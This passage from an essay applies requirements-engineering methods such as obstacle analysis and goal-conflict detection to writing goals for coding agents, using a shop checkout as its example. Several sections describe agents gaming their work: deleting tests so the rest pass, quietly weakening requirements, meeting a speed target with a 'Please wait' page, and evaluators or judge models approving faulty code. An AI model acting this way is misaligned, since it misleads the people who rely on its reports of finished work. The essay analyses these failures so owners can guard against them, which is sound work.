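├── The checkout repeats a request that had already succeeded
│   ├── The provider's reply is late or lost
│   ├── The checkout retries without knowing the result
│   └── The provider treats the retry as a new charge
├── The customer presses Pay twice, and the checkout
│   sends a charge for each press
└── The provider charges the card twice for one request
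```

Any of the three main branches is enough to cause a double charge. The first branch needs all three conditions listed under it, so removing any one of them prevents it. The tree may well be missing other causes, such as an employee re-entering an order by hand.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier also offer rules of thumb that don't require formal logic. For example, if an agent needs some information to achieve its goal, the analyst considers what happens when that information is unavailable, late or wrong. The checkout uses the provider's reply to determine whether a charge succeeded. That reply might arrive late or never, or the checkout might treat a successful charge as failed. A shop owner could find the double charge this way in a few minutes, but the rules are less accurate than the formal method and can't guarantee a complete list of obstacles.

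Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues automated part of the search in *Generating obstacle conditions for requirements completeness*, citing the limited applicability of earlier formal techniques. In van Lamsweerde's description of the method, one program finds a sequence of events in which the goal fails and another in which it succeeds. A learning program then proposes conditions that would explain the difference, and an engineer picks one. The cycle repeats until the set of obstacles is complete. For an ambulance that the service had to mobilize by phone, the first obstacle the method found was that the crew didn't respond. The method needs goals and domain knowledge written in formal logic, which a goal text in English doesn't provide.

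Failures from earlier runs are easier to use. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) treats failures of machine-learning systems as evidence of obstacles. When an automatic braking system misses a pedestrian, the paper separates two possible causes, bad weather and a pedestrian too small for the system to detect, because they break different assumptions. Adding training examples with children might fix the second. Coding agents keep detailed logs, so when a run goes wrong, its owner can use them to find the cause and add it to the next goal's obstacle tree.

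The best-known test of obstacle analysis concerns London's ambulance dispatch system, which failed twice in October and November 1992. Van Lamsweerde and Letier derived obstacles for every lowest-level goal in their model and compared them with what had gone wrong. The obstacles covered the problems that had occurred and many others that could have. But Van Lamsweerde and Letier built the model from the official inquiry into the failures, so the test is weak evidence that the method would have predicted those failures.

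### Estimating likelihood and severity

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde (2013), in *Assessing requirements-related risks through probabilistic goals and obstacles*, add probabilities to the method. Experts or past data supply the probabilities at the bottom of the obstacle tree, and two equations carry them upwards. For an obstacle O with two independent sub-obstacles, O₁ and O₂, the equations are:

```text
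Both needed:     P(O) = P(O₁) × P(O₂) × P(O | O₁, O₂)
Either enough:   P(O) = 1 − (1 − P(O₁) × P(O | O₁))
                          × (1 − P(O₂) × P(O | O₂))
```

P(O | O₁) is the probability of O when O₁ occurs. In van Lamsweerde's example, an ambulance is outside its familiar area 20% of the time and its GPS fails 10% of the time. When both happen, the crew gets lost 95% of the time, so 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 1.9% of ambulances get lost. Using the second equation to include traffic jams and breakdowns gives a 4.3% chance that an ambulance on its way arrives late.

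The severity of a violation is the goal's required success rate minus its estimated one. For the ambulance service, that is 95% minus 92.8%, or 2.2 percentage points. In van Lamsweerde's analysis, no single obstacle took the service below 95%, but getting lost and traffic jams together did. Someone who dismissed each obstacle as tolerable on its own would have missed the violation.

In the shop, the provider charges the card but replies late in 1% of checkouts. The checkout always retries, and the provider always treats the retry as a new charge. The probability of a double charge is therefore 0.01 × 1 × 1 = 1%. The owner requires 100% of checkouts to be free of double charges and gets 99%, so the severity is only one percentage point. By this measure, the double charges look less serious than the late ambulances or a speed target missed by two points. The measure counts how often a goal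 fails, but not how much harm each failure does. Van Lamsweerde suggests weighting severity by the goal's priority, and the owner would presumably give this goal a high priority.

The 1% is uncertain. Cailliau (2018), in *Software Requirements Engineering*, distinguishes physical uncertainty, such as whether a given reply will be late, from knowledge uncertainty, such as how often replies are late. Changing the system can reduce the first, but reducing the second takes more data or more experts. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde address the second in *Handling Knowledge Uncertainty in Risk-Based Requirements Engineering*. If the owner knew only that the rate was between 0.2% and 3%, they could expect 20 to 300 double charges a day. Even 20 is unacceptable, so the owner can act without a better estimate.

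Probabilities are less useful for shortcuts that the agent chooses. The goal text doesn't affect how often the provider replies late, but if deleting a test is the easiest way to make the rest pass, how often the agent does so depends on the goal and the model. Yu and Zhao's complaint that GORE treats obstacles as exceptions is partly justified here, because an agent working towards a target for hours may encounter the same shortcut repeatedly. It's safer to assume that the agent will find an easy shortcut than to guess at a rate.

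### Resolving the obstacle

Van Lamsweerde and Letier list several tactics for resolving an obstacle. The table applies the main ones to the double charge.

| Tactic | What changes | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Goal substitution | Another way to achieve the parent goal replaces the obstructed goal | The checkout only reserves the money, and a separate job collects it later, once per order |
| Agent substitution | A different agent becomes responsible for the goal | Every request carries a key unique to the order, and the provider ignores repeats |
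| Obstacle prevention | A new goal forbids the obstacle | The checkout never retries a charge whose result it doesn't know |
| Goal weakening | The goal becomes less demanding, so the obstacle no longer breaks it | The shop charges nobody twice unless the provider replies late |
| Obstacle reduction | The obstacle happens less often | The time limit rises from 300 ms to 5 seconds |
| Goal restoration | The obstacle can happen, but the system puts things right afterwards | An hourly job finds second charges and refunds them |
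| Obstacle mitigation | The obstacle can happen, but a new goal limits the harm | The shop tells customers about a second charge the same day |

The notification is a weak mitigation, which guarantees only a weaker version of the goal. A strong mitigation guarantees the parent goal even when the goal fails. In van Lamsweerde and Letier's example, a mine may flood despite its pumps, but an alarm gets the miners out in time, so nobody drowns. If the shop's parent goal is that no customer loses money, a strong mitigation would cancel the second charge before the bank takes the money. The engineer can also change the facts of the domain, or do nothing about an obstacle with minor consequences.

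Goal weakening needs particular care. Van Lamsweerde describes it as one of the most frequently used tactics, and it is sometimes right. An ambulance service can't promise on-time arrival if the ambulance breaks down on the way. The shop's owner might accept a speed target that excludes time spent waiting for the payment provider. But under the weakened rule in the table, the obstacle no longer counts as one, even though 100 customers a day still pay twice. In KAOS, the engineer has to carry a weakened condition up the goal model, which shows what the parent goals lose. A coding agent that weakens a goal in its own draft may leave no record of that loss, so the owner should decide whether to weaken a goal.

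New goals can have obstacles too. If the checkout never retries, a lost reply leaves the customer stuck. The agent could make the checkout ask the provider whether the first charge went through, but the provider might answer "no charge yet" while still processing the request. The unique key avoids both problems because a repeat is harmless whenever it arrives. This relies on the domain assumption that the provider recognizes such keys, which the owner or the agent can check in the provider's documentation.

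Here is the goal text rewritten to deal with this obstacle:

```text
Reduce the 95th-percentile response time of the checkout from 900 ms
to under 300 ms. Keep the current payment provider. All existing tests
must pass. Charge each order at most once, even if the provider charges
the card and then replies late or never. Add tests in which the mock
payment service charges the card and then replies after 2 seconds or
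not at all. If the current provider makes this impossible, stop and
explain why.
```

The rewritten text has about 430 characters, roughly a tenth of the limit. The new clause states only the outcome, so the agent can use a unique key or something better. The tests make the late reply happen every time. If the mock were late at random in 1% of requests, a test run of 100 requests would have a 37% chance of including no late reply. The rewritten text still lacks the fraud rule and the abandonment target, which need the same treatment.

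### Asking Codex to attack its own draft

Trail of Bits does an informal obstacle analysis on the goals that Codex writes. Before a run starts, the engineers ask Codex to identify how a future model might be lazy and to revise the criteria to rule this out. When a run reveals a new shortcut, they exclude it in the next version of the prompt. For example, Codex sometimes reported "no bugs found", so the engineers now treat that as an intermediate result and write the goal to require Codex to keep looking.

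This takes little effort. Asking about a "future model" may also help, as the adviser role did in Wang and Zhang's experiments, but nobody seems to have tested it. Trail of Bits doesn't compare goals that went through this step with goals that didn't.

The same model writes the draft and reviews it, which weakens the review. Looking for lazy ways to meet the criteria can expose loose criteria, but it is less likely to expose a missing one. In the shop's case, Codex might well flag double charges, a well-known danger of retrying payments. It is less likely to find that the draft lacks a rule specific to this shop, such as not confirming an order until its fraud check clears. The owner can make Codex more likely to find such gaps by giving it the interview record and asking a broader question: "How could an agent satisfy every clause of this goal and still do something I said I didn't want?"

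Detecting some shortcuts requires a measurement that doesn't depend on what the model reports, such as aicov's record of the lines Codex has read. The open-source tool *agentcov*, which does the same job, counts a line as read when the agent displays it with a common command. It separately records lines that appeared only in search results, and it reports zero coverage for files the agent never opened. If it can't interpret a command, it marks the command as unknown rather than assuming the agent read the whole file.

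Such a record shows which lines the agent displayed, but not whether it understood them. An agent could reach 100% coverage by printing every file. Making the record a target in the goal might therefore backfire, as Trail of Bits' coverage requirement for zlib did when it competed with finding bugs. The record is probably more useful as a check afterwards.

Asking a different model to look for obstacles may help more than asking the same model to look again. Asymmetric Research's *Understanding Agents* compared which parts of OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program, two models read when asked to find a serious security flaw, with five runs per model at each reasoning-effort setting. Raising GPT-5.4's effort from medium to the highest setting increased the median number of lines it read per run from about 8,300 to 17,700, but the extra lines were mostly in the same area of the code. Opus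 4.6 read about 30,000 lines per run. Across the five runs at each setting, it opened 298 to 395 different files, compared with 40 to 62 for GPT-5.4.

Asymmetric Research warns that reading more code doesn't mean analysing it better, and newer models have since replaced both of these models. The experiment also concerned reading code, not criticizing goals. Still, it suggests that asking one model to think harder can leave its blind spots in place, while another model examines different places. When Trail of Bits searched for bugs in the Rust compiler, a finding had to pass two judges, the second a different model, and then a human check. An owner could similarly have a different model review a draft goal.

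### A regret score for AI agents

*Regret Dominates Surprise* (Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) extends obstacle analysis to AI agents. It argues that van Lamsweerde and Letier's tactics don't settle when an agent should continue, reconsider, or hand over to a person. It proposes a score that estimates how likely the user is to regret letting the agent continue. The engineer sets the score's thresholds before deployment.

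```text
score = min(1, P × S / T)
```

P grows with the number of times the agent has recently prompted the user. S combines how slowly the user responds with how often the user refuses or gives up. T is the user's trust, which starts at 1 and shrinks as scores accumulate. With the standard settings, the agent interrupts its work or switches to a safe mode when the score reaches 0.6, and hands over to a person at 0.8. In one example, an elderly resident takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a medication reminder instead of the expected 5. The score is about 0.27 after two unanswered reminders and about 0.56 after five.

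The method also has a "surprise" signal, which the agent raises when it observes an outcome that the goal model doesn't include. Regret "dominates" because a high regret score triggers intervention even if a broken sensor reports nothing unusual.

Almohammadi and colleagues tested this in 100 simulated runs of 100 steps each. When the sensor froze, the full method had no silent failures, while a version that relied on surprise alone failed in 96% of runs. The full method detected risk after an average of 4.1 steps, compared with 72.0 for the surprise-only version. The comparison strongly favours the score, because the frozen sensor disables the only signal the surprise-only version has. The users and events were synthetic, and the study counted an intervention as a false alarm if it fell below the method's own threshold, whether or not there was real danger. The simulation shows that the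 mechanism works as designed, but not that the score tracks real risk.

Almohammadi and colleagues also applied the score to seven language models on 208 scenarios from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents that use tools. Only two models improved appreciably. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate rose from 84.1% to 90.9%, or 14 more scenarios, and GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 95.5% to 100%. The other five models had each refused less than 7% of the tasks without the score, and their rates changed by at most 0.6 percentage points, with one decreasing. They conclude that the method adds to a model's safety training but can't replace it, because a model that readily complies will finish the harmful task before the score reaches the threshold.

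This test applied the score only to recordings of finished runs, so it didn't show whether the score could stop an agent during a run. The researchers also graded most of the models by searching their replies for refusal phrases, which undercounts refusals. All the tasks were harmful, so the results don't show how many legitimate tasks the method would block.

Here there was also no user whose response time the score could measure, so the researchers used a severity weight for each type of harm instead, such as 9.5 for cybercrime and 4.0 for copyright. With those weights and no refusals or abandonments, the formula reaches 0.6 at the agent's second tool call for cybercrime and at its seventh for copyright. In effect, the method limited the number of tool calls, with a stricter limit for more serious categories, and somebody had to assign those categories beforehand.

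An unattended coding run has the same problem. The score depends on a user responding slowly, refusing or giving up, and no user is present during the run. The shop's agent could therefore write the faulty retry without raising the score. The owner can still adopt the idea of deciding in advance when the agent must stop, without using a score. The last sentence of the rewritten goal is such a rule, requiring the agent to stop if it can't prevent double charges with the current provider.

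## Conflict detection: finding requirements that cannot all hold

Obstacle analysis looks for conditions that make one goal fail. Conflict detection looks for conditions under which goals can be achieved separately but not together. In one of van Lamsweerde's railway examples, train doors must stay closed between stations, and they must open when someone raises an alarm. A train can obey both rules for years because they conflict only when someone raises an alarm between stations.

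This kind of conflict is a divergence. The alarm between stations is its boundary condition, the circumstances in which the goals cannot all hold. Contradictory goals can't hold together in any circumstances. For example, "Keep the current payment provider" contradicts "Move all payments to a cheaper provider", and anyone who reads both will notice. The consistency test in goal refinement catches contradictions but misses divergences, because divergent goals can all hold as long as the boundary condition doesn't occur.

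### The fraud check and the speed target

The shop's owner wanted 95% of checkout responses to take under 300 milliseconds. The owner also said the shop must not confirm an order until its fraud check clears. The wording of these two requirements does not suggest a conflict.

But suppose the logs show that the fraud check takes over 300 milliseconds for 20% of orders. For simplicity, assume that all 10,000 daily checkouts are orders and that each customer gets one response, the order confirmation.

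- The fraud check takes over 300 ms for 2,000 orders a day.
- The speed target allows only 500 slow responses a day.
- At least 1,500 customers must therefore get their response before the fraud check finishes.

To meet the speed target, the checkout would have to confirm at least 1,500 orders a day before they clear the fraud check (1,320 if only the 8,800 completed orders are counted). Speeding up the rest of the checkout can't help, because the fraud check alone takes longer than the limit for these orders.

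The agent's goal text omits the fraud rule, so an agent that follows it won't see a conflict. Adding the rule is necessary, but it makes the goal impossible to achieve. The agent might then decide for itself which requirement takes priority, since a perceived conflict is one of the reasons Wang and Zhang found for weakening a requirement. A fast mock fraud check could also hide the problem in tests, as the mock payment service hid the double charges.

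### The formal definition of divergence

The definition comes from *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering* (van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier, 1998). *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking* (Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues, 2016) states it as three conditions. Let G₁ to Gₙ be the goals, Dom the known facts about the domain, and B the boundary condition.

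```text
Inconsistency:    {G₁, …, Gₙ, B, Dom} ⊨ false
Minimality:       {every goal except Gᵢ, B, Dom} ⊭ false,
                  for each i from 1 to n
Non-triviality:   B is not simply ¬(G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ)
```

Inconsistency means that the goals can't all hold when B does. Minimality means that dropping any one goal leaves the rest compatible with B, so every goal contributes to the conflict. It also guarantees that B is possible, because an impossible B would still produce a contradiction after a goal was dropped. Non-triviality rules out the useless answer that the goals conflict whenever they aren't all met.

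For the shop, G₁ is the speed target, G₂ is the fraud rule, and Dom includes the fact that the response is the confirmation. B is "the fraud check takes over 300 ms for more than 5% of the day's orders". When B holds, the shop can still meet either goal alone, by confirming orders before the check finishes or by making every customer wait for it. B is non-trivial because it describes the fraud check and doesn't just restate that one of the goals fails.

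In this shop, B holds every day, because 20% is well above 5%. If the 20% were a fixed fact about the domain, the two requirements would contradict each other. Van Lamsweerde treats contradiction as the special case of divergence where the boundary condition is always true. The owner might be able to get a faster fraud check, so it is worth asking whether the condition could change.

### Deriving boundary conditions by hand

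An engineer can find a boundary condition by assuming that one goal holds and working backwards from the failure of another. For the shop, this takes four steps:

1. Assume the fraud rule holds, so every confirmation waits for its check.
2. Negate the speed target. More than 5% of responses now take 300 ms or longer.
3. Ask what would cause that. A response takes at least as long as the check it waits for, so slow checks on more than 5% of orders would be enough.
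4. Find out whether this happens.

An agent can do the first three steps with only the two requirements and a rough idea of how the checkout works. The last step requires a measurement of how long the fraud check takes, so an agent that never looks it up can suspect a conflict but can't confirm it.

Patterns from the 1998 paper save some of this work. Degiovanni and colleagues reproduce three of them in logical notation. In words, the "Achieve-Avoid" pattern is:

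```text
Achieve goal:         If P happens, Q must eventually follow.
Avoid goal:           Once R happens, S must not happen from then on.
Domain:               Q always involves S.
Boundary condition:   P and R are true at the same time.
```

Suppose the shop must refund every customer who returns an item, and must never send money to a card after the bank reports it stolen. If refunds always go to the original card, these goals conflict when the bank has reported that card stolen.

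The "Retraction" pattern covers goals that depend on a condition that can lapse. For example, one goal may require the shop to eventually ship every paid order, while another allows it to ship only while the payment stands. These goals conflict if a bank permanently reverses a payment before the order ships.

Van Lamsweerde's slides also suggest questions based on goal types, such as whether a goal to inform people conflicts with a goal to keep something confidential. The owner's six statements make only 15 pairs, so a person can check them all, but a conflict among three goals may not show up in any pair.

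### Automated search and its limits

Researchers have also written programs that search for boundary conditions. These programs take goals written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens always, eventually or next.

Degiovanni and colleagues' 2016 program builds a graph of all the ways to satisfy the goals together, then looks for conditions that would lead out of the graph. A solver checks each candidate against the definition, so the conditions the program reports are genuine, but it can miss others. It took less than 12 seconds on each of nine small specifications. But the results are hard to read. For a model of London's ambulance service, the only condition it found contained 58 logical operators.

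*A Genetic Algorithm for Goal-Conflict Identification* (Degiovanni, Molina and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that evolves candidate conflict conditions from pieces of the goals. In one example, a railway crossing has two goals: the gate must be closed when a train approaches, and a car and a train must never be on the crossing together. The program combines "the gate is open" with "a train is crossing", then adds "a car and a train are both crossing". The result describes a gate that opens while the train is still on the crossing, which neither goal forbids and which can lead to a collision.

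The genetic program handled six specifications that the 2016 program had failed to finish within three hours. But its slowest search took more than nine hours, and some runs on the ambulance model produced over 100 boundary conditions. *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (2022) concludes that this approach still needs to become more efficient for industrial use, and that its results may not help much with debugging.

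In *How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?*, Luo, Wan and colleagues (2021) found that most of the conditions on long lists of boundary conditions describe the same divergence. In their example, a mine's pump must be on when the water is high and off when there is methane. One complicated boundary condition covered five situations. Four of them violated the water goal regardless of the methane goal, so they weren't conflicts between the two. The fifth was high water and methane together. Their filter keeps only conditions that describe different divergences.

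Resolving one conflict can also leave others unresolved. An obvious repair for the mine is to require the pump only when the water is high and there is no methane. After this repair, the genetic program still reported 43 boundary conditions, three of them more general than the rest, while the 2016 program reported none. Some of the 43 may be duplicates, but the difference is still a good reason not to treat an empty list as proof that goals are compatible.

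These programs can't read a goal text directly. Someone would have to translate the English into logic first, and standard temporal logic can't directly express "95% of responses". A language model can read the English but may not find the conflicts. The *BASIS* study gives some reason for doubt, because its agents seldom acted on a mismatch between an instruction and the project's needs. However, such a mismatch need not involve two conflicting requirements.

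An owner can test an agent before relying on it to detect conflicts. The owner gives the agent the six requirements and the fraud-check timings, and sees whether it reports the conflict before it sets a goal. In a second session, the owner leaves out the timings. A careful agent should ask for them or look them up.

### Resolving a conflict and deciding who chooses

The tactics for resolving obstacles also work on boundary conditions. Van Lamsweerde applies one of them, goal weakening, to a train controller that tells each train what speed to reach. For safety, the commanded speed must not exceed the train's actual speed by more than a margin that depends on the distance to the next obstacle. For a smooth ride, it must exceed the actual speed by more than 7 miles per hour. The two goals conflict when the train is accelerating and the safe margin is 7 miles per hour or less. Van Lamsweerde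 keeps the safety goal and weakens the smoothness goal so that it no longer applies in those circumstances.

The engineer could choose in that case because safety goals normally take priority. The shop's owner hasn't ranked speed against fraud protection, so the agent has no such rule to follow. The table lists the main options.

| Resolution | In the shop | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the boundary condition | The same fraud check runs faster and finishes in time for at least 95% of orders | The agent, if the check stays as strict |
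| Weaken the speed target | The target excludes orders with a slow fraud check | The owner |
| Weaken the fraud rule | The shop confirms orders under $20 before they clear | The owner |
| Repair the damage afterwards | The shop confirms early and cancels any order that fails its check | The owner |
| Assign the check to someone else | A faster outside service checks for fraud | The owner |
| Replace a goal | The shop acknowledges the order quickly and confirms it later | The owner |

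A reasonable rule is that the agent may choose a resolution that leaves every stated requirement intact and changes nothing that customers, staff or suppliers would notice. If a resolution weakens a requirement, ranks one above another, or changes how the product behaves, the user should decide. Even the technical fix in the top row can require the user's decision. If the agent starts each fraud check earlier, when the customer enters a card number, the shop also checks people who never place an order, and the owner may have to pay for those checks.

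This decision is still necessary when the resolution is automated. *ACoRe* (2023) describes a method that automatically modifies a specification to remove the conflicts found in it. For the shop, weakening either the fraud rule or the speed target would remove the conflict, but logic alone can't determine which change the owner would accept. Luo and colleagues cite the 1998 paper for the view that producing reasonable revised goals is an open problem because it takes so much experience.

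### Acknowledging the order before confirming it

Asking why the owner wants each requirement suggests a better resolution than dropping one. The owner wants the speed target because customers leave while waiting, and the fraud rule because a confirmation commits the shop to an order that may be fraudulent. Waiting customers may only need to know that the shop has received their order, and the shop can tell them that without committing to it.

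The checkout can therefore acknowledge each order in under 300 milliseconds and confirm it once the fraud check clears. For the 8,000 orders with a fast check, the confirmation may follow almost immediately. The other 2,000 customers see an acknowledgement first. The speed target and the fraud rule can now both hold, because the response that has to be fast is no longer the confirmation. The owner could put the change into the goal text like this:

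```text
When a customer places an order, show "We have received your order" in
under 300 ms for at least 95% of orders. Confirm an order only after its
fraud check clears. If the check fails, cancel the order and tell the
customer.
```

This takes little code, but it's a product decision. Some customers will read "received" as "confirmed" and be annoyed by a later cancellation. Someone has to decide whether the shop reserves the stock in the meantime, when it charges the card, and how long a customer may wait for an answer. The owner also has to accept that the speed target now applies to the acknowledgement. If customers mainly want to know that their purchase has gone through, a fast acknowledgement may do little to reduce abandonment.

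An agent could also use the same change to cheat, since a page that immediately displays "Please wait" meets almost any response-time target. The change resolves the conflict if the owner agreed to measure the acknowledgement, but an agent that made it without asking has redefined "response" to suit itself. The benchmark result is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to check whether the owner agreed.

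### One outcome per agent

Some goals are logically compatible but compete for the agent's effort. In zlib, for example, Codex pursued coverage over bugs. Trail of Bits reports that whenever one goal included both finding bugs and reaching high coverage, the agent did one far better than the other.

An agent with unlimited time could both read all the code and search it thoroughly. The two goals conflict when a run is too short to do both well (the boundary condition), which is probably true of most runs.

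Trail of Bits' solution was to give each agent one outcome, as it did with the separate sessions for zlib. For the Rust compiler, a coordinating program started a session for each past bug that Rust's maintainers had marked as critical, and each session looked for a new bug with the same root cause. Every Rust bug the team submitted came from this system. Trail of Bits says splitting up the zlib work was drastically better but gives no figures. The split also changed how much of the code each agent had to search.

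*Requirements Interaction Management* (2003), a survey of how requirements affect one another, points out that satisfying one requirement can help or hinder another. This makes many requirements hard to work on separately. Bug hunting, by contrast, is unusually easy to divide, because finding a bug in one part of the code rarely makes it harder to find one in another.

Suppose the shop's owner gives one agent the speed target and another the job of improving fraud protection. The speed agent cuts the 95th-percentile response time to 280 milliseconds. The fraud agent, working on a separate copy, adds a check that takes 50 milliseconds on every order. Both report success, but the combined checkout has a 95th-percentile response time of 330 milliseconds. Working separately, the agents also won't find a compromise like the acknowledgement, because neither has a reason to look for one.

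The owner can keep most of the benefit by giving each agent one outcome to achieve, along with every rule about what must stay true or never happen. Trail of Bits' own goals have roughly this form. For example, the Kubernetes goal that Codex wrote is to find one critical bug, with several rules about what counts. The owner then needs to test the combined result, because two changes that each follow every rule can still break one when combined.

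### Negotiating requirements through formal argument

*ArgRE*, the negotiation system based partly on KAOS, assigns different qualities, such as safety and efficiency, to separate language-model agents and has them argue within one process. In an example about a self-driving car, the safety agent proposes allowing 500 milliseconds to verify the combined sensor data, while the efficiency agent proposes combining the data within 30 milliseconds. *ArgRE* criticizes systems that would merge these into a compromise value without recording which concern took priority. A midpoint of 265 milliseconds, for example, would be about half the safety agent's figure and almost nine times the efficiency agent's limit.

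ArgRE treats every proposal, critique and refinement as an argument and records which arguments attack which. A critique attacks the proposal it criticizes. A refinement attacks the original proposal and the critique it answers. A language model can add attacks between arguments from different pairs of agents if the arguments' conflict score is above a threshold.

The system then calculates which arguments to accept, using a theory that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung developed in the 1990s. No two accepted arguments may attack each other, and for every attack on an accepted argument, some accepted argument must attack the attacker. The shop's conflict would look like this:

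```text
Proposal:     Confirm every order in under 300 ms.
Critique:     That confirms some orders before they clear.
              (attacks the proposal)
Refinement:   Acknowledge in under 300 ms, confirm after clearance.
              (attacks the proposal and the critique)
```

Nothing attacks the refinement, so ArgRE would accept it and reject the other two. The calculation doesn't assess whether the refinement is good. If an agent had instead suggested confirming small orders early and nobody had objected, ArgRE would have accepted that for the same reason.

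Dung's theory also shows when a choice between requirements remains. If two requirements attack each other and nothing else attacks either, the cautious "grounded" method accepts neither, while the "preferred" method gives two possible answers, each containing one of the requirements. In the evaluation, the two methods always agreed when agents negotiated only in pairs, but they could disagree once ArgRE included conflicts across pairs. Such a disagreement would be a good signal for a coding agent to ask the user.

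The evaluation of ArgRE covered five case studies and 30 runs. Independent evaluators scored ArgRE's justifications for its decisions 4.32 on average, compared with 3.07 for merging requirements without formal argument. ArgRE covered 84.7% of the compliance requirements, while the comparison systems covered about 48%. It preserved the meaning of the requirements about as well as a version without the argument step, with a text-similarity score of 94.9%.

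These results suggest that formal argument makes decisions easier to explain and audit. They don't measure how many of the real conflicts the agents found, or whether the people affected would have made the same choices. ArgRE averaged only 40.9% on its own measure of how completely it traces decisions. An owner could still adopt the simplest part of the method by having the agent record each conflict, the options it considered, and the reason for the choice.

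### Conflicts with people nobody interviewed

Different people often want different things from the same system. In van Lamsweerde's library example, the staff want borrowers to return books within two weeks, while borrowers want to keep them as long as they need. An agent that interviewed only the staff would write a consistent goal with a two-week limit. Logical checking would not reveal the conflict, because the borrowers' goal isn't in the record.

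Van Lamsweerde's survey describes a negotiation process by Barry Boehm and colleagues that avoids this. It begins by identifying everyone involved and what each wants. The participants then record the conflicts, with their risks and uncertainties, and negotiate a set of goals that everyone accepts. A coding agent that interviews one user skips most of the first step.

In the shop, the fraud investigators might want a full day to review doubtful orders, but the owner might expect every customer to hear back within an hour. The warehouse might start packing as soon as an order appears on its list, even if the shop hasn't confirmed it. The new acknowledgement could cause both problems, and the owner may not know about either.

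KAOS lets an engineer record who asked for each goal. If the owner's name is beside all six of the shop's requirements, the list may be missing requirements from the people who handle fraud and packing. The agent can ask the owner about these people and look for signs of other users in the project, such as a report that the fraud team runs every morning.

A language model could also argue for the fraud team, as ArgRE's agents do for safety and efficiency. That might produce useful questions, but the model's answers would still be assumptions, and it couldn't agree to anything on the investigators' behalf. If the owner can't reach the fraud team before the run, the goal could limit the agent to preparing the acknowledgement on a separate branch, and the owner could release it after the team has seen it.

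## Choosing the evidence that the work is done

The shop's requirements no longer conflict, but the agent still needs a completion check, which is the test or judgement that determines when it has met them. The check is as much a part of the goal as the target is, because a long run stops when the check passes. The run ends with the work unfinished if the check is too easy, and uses up its budget if the check is impossible to pass.

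OpenAI recommends naming, before a run starts, the commands or artifacts that prove progress. According to the company's guide, Codex stops when it is confident that it has reached the stopping condition, so the basis for that confidence matters.

### Who decides that a run is finished

In Claude Code, a separate small model decides after each turn whether the condition holds. If it doesn't, Claude uses the model's reason to guide its next turn. The small model sees only the conversation and doesn't run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises users to write a condition that Claude's own output can demonstrate, with a stated check such as "`npm test` exits 0".

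Suppose Claude runs the shop's benchmark and gets a 95th-percentile response time of 280 milliseconds. The small model can check that 280 is less than 300, and it can detect if Claude claims success without having run anything. But it can't detect that the benchmark used a mock payment service unless that appears in the conversation. OpenHands, another coding agent, has a similar command, in which a second model checks the transcript for file contents, command output and test results that prove completion. If it never finds them, the loop stops after a fixed number of rounds.

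In Codex, the working agent audits itself. The hidden message that 60ke reproduces tells it to treat completion as unproven, and not to count failing to find obvious remaining work as proof. This agent can open any file and rerun any test, so it can get much better evidence than Claude Code's small model. But it also has the same misunderstandings it had when it wrote the code. If it took "response" to mean a page that says "Please wait", it will probably make the same mistake in the audit.

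The user can also rely on evidence other than a model's judgement. In Claude Code, a Stop hook defined in the settings file can run a script after every turn. The user can also keep some tests hidden from the agent, or try the software themselves.

| What decides | Evidence available | Who wrote the criteria | Errors likely to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's small model | The conversation, including any output Claude displayed | Whoever wrote the condition, often Claude | A check run on the wrong thing, or a fault that never appeared in the output |
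| Codex's working agent | The files, the tests and the thread | The agent, from the goal text | Its own misreadings |
| A fixed script | Whatever the script measures | The script's author | Anything the script doesn't measure |
| Hidden tests | The finished software's behaviour | Someone other than the working agent | Requirements that no test covers |
| A person | The software in use and the purpose behind it | The person | Rare faults, and anything the person has no time to try |

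The first two arrangements start from the goal text, so they miss any rule it leaves out. A script, a hidden test or a person can catch a missing rule, but only if whoever writes the script or test goes back to the interview record, or the person trying the software remembers the rule.

### Using a second model as the judge

In March 2026, Anthropic described a more elaborate arrangement that uses three agents to build whole applications over several hours. The planner expands a prompt of one to four sentences into a product specification. The generator writes the code, one feature at a time. The evaluator uses Playwright, a browser-automation tool, to click through the running application as a user would.

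Before the generator writes code for a feature, it proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and they go back and forth until they agree on a "sprint contract". These contracts could be very detailed. In a project to build a video game maker, the contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria for the level editor. Once the code is written, the evaluator tests the work against the criteria and grades it on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator gets a list of what went wrong.

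Anthropic compared this three-agent system with a single agent, using the same one-sentence prompt and the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, for both. The single agent's program looked fine at first, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent system produced a working game with some rough physics, but cost over 20 times as much. This was one pair of runs, judged by the person who designed the system, so it is only limited evidence of how the two approaches compare.

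In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, decided they weren't a big deal, and approved the work. The designer spent several rounds reading its logs, finding judgements he disagreed with and rewriting its instructions. With a newer model, Opus 4.6, he dropped the sprints and moved the evaluation to the end of the build. The evaluator was still useful. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. Anthropic advises paying for an evaluator when the task is beyond what the model does reliably alone.

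In a sprint contract, two agents agree on what "done" means, working from a specification that a third agent wrote. For the game maker, the user supplied one sentence, which the planner turned into 16 features, including music and an AI-assisted level designer, and there was no step for the user to approve them. If the shop's agents negotiated a contract from a goal text with no fraud rule, they could agree on 27 sensible criteria and still build a checkout that confirms fraudulent orders.

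Other evidence about models as judges is less encouraging. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models each review 2,180 pieces of finished code, half of them wrong. The models were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Seven of them accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong code. The other three were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

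I think these findings fit together better than they seem to at first.

Anthropic's evaluator had detailed criteria, a running application and several rounds of tuning, and many of the faults it found would be obvious to a user within minutes. The agent that wrote the wrong code in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment had already failed to catch the errors.

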